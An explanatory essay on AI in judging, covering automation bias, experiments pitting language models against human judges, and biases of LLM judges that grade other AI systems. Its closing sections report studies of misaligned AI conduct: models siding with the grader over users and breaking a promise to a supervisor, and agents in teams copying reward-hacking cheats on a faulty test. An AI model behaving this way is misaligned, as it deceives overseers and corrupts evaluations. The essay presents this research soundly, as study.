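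His award cited legal writings and court decisions that did not exist or were about something else. Osman and the association asked the Superior Court to annul the award, which it did in April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the false sources were the only ones the arbitrator had added to those the parties had cited. The court concluded that he had probably handed part of his decision-making role to AI. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

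The court objected to how the first arbitrator had reached his decision. The parties had chosen him in particular to decide their dispute and give his own reasons, and checking the authorities might have led him to reconsider. The court did not find that the claim was in time. It rejected a separate argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public order, and it stressed that it could not review whether an arbitrator had interpreted the law correctly. A new arbitrator could therefore dismiss the claim again.

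The judgment forbids arbitrators to delegate the decision itself without the parties' agreement, but it does not forbid them to use AI. The court accepted that AI can legitimately help legal professionals with some tasks. It also said that whether a false citation justifies annulment depends on how serious the defect is and whether it probably affected the result. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court held decision-makers to a stricter duty than lawyers when they use AI, because a ruling's legitimacy rests on the decision-maker's own reasoning.

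Arbitration Matters suggests that the parties could agree to let AI decide some or all of a dispute. A losing party would then have much weaker grounds to complain that the arbitrator had relied on AI. The court did not have to settle that question because the parties in this case had made no such agreement.

The case shows that an experienced decision-maker can make a serious error of commission when the stakes are real, but not how often this happens. Invented authorities are also unusually easy to discover, because a lawyer can search for them and find nothing. If the software had cited real decisions but described them wrongly, Osman's lawyers would have had much more trouble proving that the arbitrator had not thought the matter through.

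### What reduces over-reliance

Some remedies have worked in the laboratory. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer automation errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Judges already answer for their rulings in some sense, but appeal courts see only a small part of their work, and an arbitrator whose awards almost nobody can appeal faces even less review.

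*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by the same three researchers and Rosenblatt, compared individuals with crews of two and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events and follow bad directives. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Perhaps people can learn to question a directive more easily than to notice that one is missing. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider research that training and instructions cannot fully prevent automation bias.

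JudgeGPT's training took a different approach, steering judges towards tasks in which mistakes are easier to see. Judges with specific training used the tool relatively more to improve and summarise text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where it is more likely to invent an answer. But they may still have delegated more in total, because they sent many more prompts. A fifth of all prompts delegated substantive work, and since these judges sent about 98% of all prompts, about a fifth of their own prompts did too. That is roughly 42 such prompts per judge, while judges with only the general course sent about 25 prompts each in total.

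Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some used in criminal proceedings. The company that provides such a system must enable the people who oversee it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first named in any EU law.

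They doubt that the duty falls on the right party. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the court decides how many cases a judge must review in a day. If heavy workloads cause people to stop checking, as in the attention account, the provider can do little about it. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but only providers have a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias.

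The duty is also hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a judge who has read the warning many times may no longer notice it. A regulator cannot easily prove that the judge relied too much on the machine, because that usually requires knowing what the judge should have decided. Skitka could measure participants' errors against instruments that were always right, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many rulings it is difficult or impossible to identify a correct outcome.

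A judge could be aware of automation bias and still sign a bad draft at the end of a long day. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of people's awareness of it. For instance, a regulator could require courts to include closed cases with known errors in judges' training and publish how many errors the judges caught. This would work for errors such as a wrong date or an invented precedent, but not for a criminal sentence on which reasonable judges would disagree.

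## Tests of AI rulings, and whether distrust is a mistake

Someone who prefers a human judge to a machine shows algorithm aversion only if the machine judges at least as well. Chen and colleagues gave participants a story that said the two were equally competent, but this doesn't show how well real systems judge. Other researchers have looked for evidence of that by giving language models cases that human judges had already decided, and by simulating what would have happened if an algorithm had made bail decisions.

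### A war crimes appeal

In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal closely modelled on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting the crimes of an army he supported. The main legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards those crimes.

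Spamann and Klöhn created four versions of the case by combining two precedents (earlier rulings) with two defendants, a *2 × 2 design*. Some judges received a precedent that required no such proof and so favoured upholding the conviction. Others received one that did require it and so favoured reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Precedent is a proper reason for a ruling, but a defendant's later conduct has little bearing on whether he aided a crime. If judges treat Horvat and Vuković differently under the same precedent, sympathy is probably affecting them.

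In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each version of the case 25 times on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. They compared its rulings with those of the judges and of 91 law students from a later experiment. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the published differences between the groups.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
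|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured reversal, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges upheld 93% of Vuković's convictions but only 56% of Horvat's, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. Nearly all of the judges' sympathy is in the first row, though. The 31 judges were split among four versions, so each version had about eight judges, and two or three of them could have changed that version's percentage considerably.

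GPT-4o also followed precedent less faithfully than this comparison suggests, because it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. The students followed the precedents more closely, though GPT-4o wasn't necessarily wrong, since the precedents were persuasive rather than binding.

Posner and Saran repeated the test with newer models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, responded to precedent but not to sympathy. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, responded to both. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also from April 2025, varied with the randomness setting, and at one setting it tended to rule against the precedent. So these models commonly do not respond to sympathy, but some do.

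### A car accident

War crimes appeals are not typical work for judges, so for *Silicon Formalism* (2026) Posner and Saran used a more ordinary case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. In the case, Beatrice Parker is badly injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska law does not. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other.

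The judge has to decide which state's law applies. Half of the versions are set in a Wyoming court, where a firm rule requires the judge to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others are set in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. The table shows how often each decider followed the law, interpreted this way.

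| Decider | Released | Followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| 61 federal judges | – | 52% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 75% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 100% |

GPT-5 was right in all 200 runs, and Posner and Saran found its written opinions clear and accurate. The judges did little better than chance. They had only 50 minutes and worked without clerks or colleagues, so they would presumably do better in a real court.

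Some of the judges' departures from the law may not have been errors. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard lets judges choose the law of the accident state. If the eight versions count equally, the judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77% of the time and South Dakota's standard about 45% of the time. GPT-5's lead is therefore about 23 points under Wyoming's clear rule, while its lead under South Dakota's vague standard is much harder to interpret.

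The judges also seem to have disliked the limit on damages. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. Perhaps they thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman two-thirds of her compensation.

### Sentences and irrelevant details

Accuracy is harder to measure for criminal sentences than in either of these cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Every model also came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically did, and the study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

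The first finding is more convincing than the conclusion. Suppose three judges give sentences of 4, 6 and 11 years, which average 7, and a model always gives 8. The model is 1 year from the average, while the judges are on average 2.7 years from it. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model is off by 4 years and the judges by an average of 3. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. Closeness to the average is a sign of accuracy only if the judges' errors roughly cancel out, and they won't if judges as a group are too harsh or too lenient.

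Models may also respond to details that should not matter. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025: ChatGPT 5 Instant, ChatGPT 5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. One test concerned the *virtuous victim effect*, the tendency to think better of people because someone has harmed them. In one version of a story, a classmate borrows Lucia's iPad and returns it, and in the other the classmate breaks it. People rate Lucia's character about 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale when she is a victim, while the models rated it 0.5 to 1.9 points higher.

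Liu also tested *halo effects*, in which one impressive trait affects unrelated judgments. The models did better here. In the human research Liu used as a benchmark, prestigious companies paid about three times as much as ordinary ones for similar discrimination. The ratio was roughly one and a half to two for four of the models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human figure. An expert witness's university made much less difference to the models than to people. These comparisons are rough, because the earlier human studies used different stories and Liu ran each prompt only ten times.

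The models were not always consistent, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Damages have no natural ceiling, so they may vary more at random than prison terms do. By contrast, Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports far less variability in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash than in lay people and legal professionals, across about 50,000 decisions. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They were more consistent than human jurors but had the same psychological biases.

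### The people nobody released

Bail decisions seem to offer a better test, because a released defendant either returns to court or doesn't. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges' bail decisions with those of an algorithm that predicts what defendants will do if released. The comparison has the same problem as the Wisconsin bail trial, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

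Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 80 of them, and 8 of those miss court. An algorithm that uses only the records would release all 100. If the 20 people the judge jailed are like the rest, 2 more would miss court. But she may have jailed them because of something she noticed in the courtroom, in which case perhaps 10 of them would miss court. Researchers can't tell which is true from the court's data, because those 20 were never released. They call this the *selective labels* problem.

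Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem by using differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Say that a lenient judge releases 90 in 100 and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm can then pick 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The other 80 really did go free, so the researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. This method does not help with people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for them the researchers had to try different assumptions.

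A second difficulty is that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have judged the risk correctly but wanted the defendant to keep his job. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail decisions partly because the law restricts what judges may consider in them. They also checked several other aims judges might have, including preventing violent crime and reducing racial disparities.

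In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk, and gave too much weight to the current charge. An algorithm trained to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, which suggests that much of their error came from inconsistency.

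Other algorithms have done worse. In the Wisconsin trial of a risk score, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. Even the data that Kleinberg used do not clearly support replacing judges altogether. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 analysis by Ashesh Rambachan in which an algorithm improved outcomes when it took over only the decisions where judges made systematic mistakes, but when it took over every decision, the result depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

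### The case against distrust

These results tempt people to conclude that distrust of AI judges is irrational. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI judges reach the correct ruling more often than human judges.
2. People who distrust AI judges know this, or could easily find out.
3. Nothing matters in a judge except how often the rulings are correct.
4. It is irrational to prefer a judge who you know is worse at the only thing that matters.

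The fourth premise is hard to dispute, at least for people who want a correct ruling rather than a favourable one. The other premises are less certain.

The first premise is false as a general statement, because "AI judges" do not have a single level of accuracy. GPT-5 beat the judges in the accident case, but GPT-4.1 did not. It is plausible that some systems are more accurate than judges at applying clear rules to agreed facts, and perhaps at predicting who will miss court. But this narrower claim does not cover finding the facts. Posner and Saran gave the model a finished record, whereas a trial judge often has to decide which witness is lying.

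The second premise requires a litigant to know a lot. GPT-4.1 came out almost a year after GPT-4o, from the same company, but scored 40 points lower in the accident case. A litigant who relied on GPT-4o's success would have greatly overestimated GPT-4.1. To know that a particular AI judge is accurate, he would need tests of the version that will decide his case, on cases like his. If he has only the operator's assurance, he can reasonably doubt it, as many participants in the robot court experiments apparently did. His doubt is less reasonable if good tests exist and he ignores them.

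### When there is no agreed answer

The first premise also assumes that cases have correct answers. Many do, such as a case that depends on whether John Smith's lens has a smudge. In harder cases competent judges disagree, and then it is unclear what it would mean for the machine to be more accurate. Posner and Saran conclude that their war crimes experiment offers no objective standard for saying whether GPT-4o or the judges decided better.

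They do think one clue favours the judges. GPT-4o ruled much like law students, and few people would want students to replace experienced judges. But this doesn't show that the judges ruled better, because students might be worse at most of a judge's job and still be better at applying a precedent within an hour. GPT-4o and the students may also have reached similar results in different ways, since students mentioned policy in 63% of their explanations and GPT-4o never did.

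A defender of AI judges can reply that the lack of a correct answer doesn't favor human judges, since they don't have one either. Where several rulings are acceptable, we can still ask that similar people get similar rulings, and human courts do poorly at this. Mullainathan, who worked on the bail study, says that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's decisions vary from day to day.

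That reply has some merit, but a model is consistent because it settles an open question the same way for everyone, and different models settle it differently. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked five models whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. Vanderbilt Law School's article on the study reports that, of two models from 2025, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. A court that bought one of them would be choosing a view of contracts, probably without noticing. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, make the related point that judges who consult models to find the ordinary meaning of legal words still have to make discretionary choices.

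### Mistakes that everyone shares

Even where the correct answer is clear, an error rate doesn't measure how the errors are spread. When one model decides every case, a flaw in it affects every case of the relevant kind. Errors that tend to occur together because they have a common cause are called *correlated errors*.

GPT-4.1's 50% score in the accident case is close to the judges' 52%, but it got every South Dakota run right and every Wyoming run wrong. Posner and Saran suggest that it always favoured the law of the state where both friends lived. If Wyoming's courts used GPT-4.1, every litigant in Parker's position would get the wrong state's law, whereas most would get the right one from human judges.

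Correlation also weakens appeals. Suppose human arbitrators get 10% of camera disputes wrong, for unrelated reasons, and a model gets 5% wrong. John should prefer the model if he gets only one hearing. Now suppose that a panel of three decides by majority. The chance that at least two of three humans are wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The human panel is wrong 2.8% of the time. If three copies of the model all make the same mistakes, their panel is still wrong 5% of the time, so it is less accurate than the human panel even though a single model is more accurate than a single human arbitrator. A retailer with thousands of disputes could also learn what causes the model to make mistakes and exploit it, while John, who has only one case, could not.

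But human errors are correlated too. The judges in the accident case mostly erred in the same direction, away from the limit on damages, and judges share well-documented biases. If all three arbitrators distrust customers, a panel does not help John much. A shared error is also easier to find and correct than thousands of unrelated ones, because testers can run the model on any number of closed cases and a single fix helps everyone. A court could have a different model hear appeals, if it had checked that the two models make different mistakes. So correlation is a good reason to distrust a model that nobody has tested this way, but a weaker reason once the model has been tested.

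### Wanting more than accuracy

The third premise, that only correct rulings matter, would surprise most litigants. They may also want honest reasons, someone to hold responsible, or mercy.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner said it is unclear whether the reasons a model gives actually drive its decisions. That is a reason to distrust AI judges, but it also applies to the federal judges in his own comparison. Sympathy apparently influenced their rulings on the war crimes appeal, and none of them mentioned it. In three of the 31 cases, a judge's explanation supported the opposite ruling, which never happened in GPT-4o's 100 runs.

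Accountability gives humans a clearer advantage. Citizens can influence who becomes a judge, and a judge can answer criticism. Posner wants humans to decide close cases for this reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But many judges are almost impossible to remove, and most of their rulings attract no public attention. A legislature could also make a court answer for the software it uses. The court would then be responsible for buying the system, but John would still not have a person who decided his case and can say why.

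The models differ most from people in showing mercy. Katz and Zamir found that people balanced law and justice, whereas models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. GPT-4o was similarly rigid in the war crimes case. When Posner and Saran told it to reason as a *legal realist*, someone who thinks judges should and do consider more than formal rules, it still upheld Horvat's conviction every time and merely added moral arguments for doing so. Newer models may be easier to steer, but GPT-5 got its perfect score in the accident case by applying the limit on damages whenever the law required it, however badly Parker was hurt.

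A person can understand how accurate GPT-5 is and still want a judge who can bend the law for Parker. But human judges show mercy unevenly. Horvat got more of it than Vuković, although sympathy was supposed to be irrelevant, and a defendant who cannot win a court's sympathy may be better off with a machine. Mercy to one party can also cost the other money. If the judge ignores the limit, Rodgers owes $750,000 instead of $250,000, and he would have to pay roughly half of the full amount himself. It is reasonable to accept a somewhat higher risk of error in one's own case in order to have a judge who can show mercy, but harder to justify imposing that risk on Rodgers.

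## Experiments on AI systems that judge other AI systems

Many AI rulings concern the work of other AI systems and involve no litigant like Parker or Rodgers. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores, compares or rules on the outputs or conduct of other AI systems. Developers use LLM judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) dates the practice to 2023, when researchers introduced two ways of testing chatbots, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and showed that strong models could do rating work previously done by people.

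### How an LLM judge works

Suppose the retailer that sold John Smith his camera wants a chatbot to answer complaints. It tests two candidates on John's message about the smudge:

1. The retailer writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. It might ask whether the reply states the refund rules correctly and whether it deals with the smudge.
2. Software sends the judge the rubric, John's message and the two replies, labelled A and B.
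3. The judge outputs a verdict, such as "A", sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Researchers can also record the probability the model gives each verdict, which shows how close the decision was.
4. The software swaps the replies and asks again, in case the judge favours whichever comes first.

An AI judge can also score one answer at a time. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate business proposals from 1 to 7 for ethics and for business quality, five times each. It also judged the conduct of AI agents building medical software, reading their transcripts and recording whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix the problem. It could answer yes only if it quoted evidence from the transcript.

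The same verdict can serve several purposes. In evaluation, the retailer buys the chatbot that wins more comparisons. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and the training process changes the chatbot so that it earns more reward. In monitoring, an unfavorable verdict can trigger an alert to a person or stop the chatbot from acting. A mistaken verdict probably does the most damage in training, because the chatbot learns from it.

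How often LLM judges agree with people depends heavily on what they judge. On court opinions, the lawyers in the JudgeGPT trial agreed with a GPT model about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement on advertising. Language models and a few people chose between products from two descriptions, one written by a person and one by GPT-4. The models chose GPT-4's description 89% of the time and the people 36%, so they can have agreed on at most 47% of the pairs (36% where both chose GPT-4's text and 11% where both chose the person's). Even high agreement would not prove that a judge is impartial, since people and models can share a bias.

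### Order and length

An impartial judge should reach the same verdict whichever answer it reads first. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair of texts to five models in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product 73% of the time when GPT-4 had written one of the two descriptions. GPT-4 chose the first film in 73% of comparisons of plot summaries, but it chose the second scientific paper slightly more often when comparing abstracts.

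Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed these data and found that, in the median run, the judge reversed its verdict on 40% of the items when the same two texts were shown in the opposite order. The share ranged from 8% to 84%.

Showing each pair in both orders stops position from favouring either author, but it also hides how strong the judge's other preferences are. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a judge picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% it picks the model's text nine times out of ten. The model's text then wins

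0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

or 58% of the time. This judge looks almost neutral, but it strongly favours the model whenever it pays attention to the text.

Another documented bias of LLM judges is a preference for wordy answers, which Haverals and Martin (2025) list in *The human-authorship halo*. When Laurito and colleagues first asked models to write abstracts, the results were two to three times as long as the human ones, so they guarded against this bias by telling the models to match the human length.

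### Does a model favour its own work?

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favoured their own summaries of news articles, and linked this *self-preference* to the models' ability to recognise those summaries. Self-preference would be a serious problem for a company that uses a model to grade that model's successor.

But a model may vote for its own answer because that answer is better, so later researchers looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that this was still not enough to establish bias. A model that gets a question wrong probably finds it hard, so it may also struggle to judge other answers to it, and some of its votes for itself may be little better than guesses.

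To solve this, they replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked again. If the judge votes for the other model's bad answer just as often, it judges that question poorly but does not favour its own answer. The table, calculated from the published results, shows the average probability of a vote for the bad answer.

| Judge | Task | Its own bad answer | Another model's bad answer | Difference (points) |
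|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open-ended requests | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Open-ended requests | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |

The older method would have counted the first row as self-preference, even though Llama judged its own mistakes more harshly than those of other models. In reproductions of four earlier studies, Roytburg and colleagues found that poor judging explained about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and that only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

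The self-preference that remains after the correction may still matter, because developers usually want their largest models as judges. On open-ended requests, the three smallest Qwen models showed none, but in the larger ones it grew with size, reaching 11.9 points in the 32B model. However, these results come from one family of models and one set of requests, and other language models decided which answers were worse.

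Żatuchin reviews further studies, which have mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested 20 AI judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Z.-Y. Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style, so a large part of self-preference seems to be a preference for a familiar style. Awuni and colleagues found that judges also favour models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The retailer would therefore do well to choose a judge unrelated to either chatbot.

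Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that AI judges show some favouritism towards their own answers even when they grade with a detailed rubric. On an index where 1 means no self-preference, judges scored 1.88 on programming problems when they correctly identified the code as their own. Self-preference also grew with the length of the answer, perhaps because long answers are harder to check.

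These biases can affect job applicants. According to *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, from TRAILS, an American research institute on trustworthy AI, software that screens applicants may favour résumés written by the model it uses. An applicant who wrote her own résumé would then lose out to one who happened to use the employer's model.

### A shared taste for model-written text

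Laurito and colleagues tested whether AI judges also favour text by any language model over text by a person. They collected 109 product descriptions, 100 abstracts and 250 film summaries written by people, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review and which film to buy. The table shows how often the models and people chose the item with the model-written text.

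| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific paper | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Film | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

People liked GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries too, so some of the models' preference may reflect good writing. Laurito and colleagues call the models' preference a bias only where it is stronger than people's. They base that comparison on 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, but the 53-point gap for GPT-4's product descriptions is too large to be explained by a few unusual research assistants. And even if people's taste is not the standard of good writing, a shopper who delegates a purchase presumably wants something close to her own taste.

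Żatuchin used the same data to test whether models favored their own text. For product descriptions, models chose their own text over the human's 78.8% of the time, and chose other models' text over the human's 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would very probably have revealed an advantage of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. Anyone can recalculate the figures from the public data.

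The five models thus seem to share a preference, though this may not hold for models released after 2024. A panel of judges from different companies would guard against self-preference but do little about this shared preference, a form of correlated error. The retailer would notice the problem if it compared a chatbot's replies with its human staff's. The judge might prefer the chatbot's replies, while John preferred a plain note from someone who had looked at his photographs.

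### When the judge knows who wrote it

Haverals and Martin tested how judgments change when judges are told who wrote each text, which Laurito's models were not. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels and some saw reversed labels.

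| Labels | Models choosing GPT-4's passage | People choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Reversed | 64.1% | 61.5% |

This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the passages are identical and only the label changes. Moving the "human" label from Queneau's passage to GPT-4's raised GPT-4's share by 34.3 points among the models and 13.7 among the people. The models' aversion persisted when the labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and also, at 25.8 points, when 14 models judged passages written by all 14 of them. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned a human prejudice in training and exaggerated it.

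The result is compatible with Laurito's, because a label saying who wrote a text is a different cue from the text's style. A judge may like model-written prose but give it a lower score when told that a model wrote it. Developers can easily remove the label, but they would have to rewrite the text to remove the style.

Literary style is a matter of taste, and people are also more averse to algorithms for subjective tasks. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) used a wider range of tasks and adapted two experiments first run on people. In one, based on work by Castelo and colleagues, eight models from 2024 or earlier rated their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. They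 rated the machine even lower when the prompt called it an "LLM agent" instead of an algorithm.

The other experiment, based on Dietvorst's forecasting studies, produced the opposite bias. The models saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, then bet an imaginary $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Each was the better predictor half the time, but when the task was to predict reoffending, the models bet on the algorithm 69.6% of the time. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, they bet on the algorithm even when its record was much worse.

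When Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models, most of this had disappeared. The average trust ratings were close to equal, and the models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor. The bets still slightly favored the algorithm, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Haverals and Martin collected their main results in spring 2025, so the aversion they measured may also have changed since. The two studies concern advice and literary taste, and a model that acts on another system's ruling might treat the label differently.

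### Training and the grader's wishes

A model under training gets its reward from a *grader*, an automated process that scores its outputs and may itself be an LLM judge. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Nobody can tell which it has learned as long as the two are the same.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a way to test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or the users'. They made two copies of each of four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained the copies further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded code with double quotation marks, while users preferred single ones. The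 other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then uses more double quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The increase was clear in some tasks and doubtful in others. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the results changed little over training, which makes it less likely that the later versions were just better at absorbing documents.

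Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could then finish its task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Gap (points) |
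|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader. When its documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more reliably than the early version did, so a developer who tested it only in that condition would have been wrongly reassured. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

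These findings come from a single training run, and safety training might have changed the outcome. But if the pattern is general, a judge's biases also affect the behavior of systems trained on its scores. Suppose the retailer trains its chatbot with a judge that cannot check the refund rules but gives higher scores to answers that sound confident. The chatbot may learn to tell John confidently that he has no claim.

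### Rulings that other agents can see

Agents that work in teams may see how a judge ruled on their teammates, and a ruling can then work like a precedent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, as if an addition program had to return 5 for 2 + 2. An agent could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer just for that test. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

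Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed its description in the record. With the label "accepted", 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced this only to 68%. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated.

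Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably right. First, agents see the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. Second, the cheat's code shows them how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the code. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore help, though Vaid did not test this.

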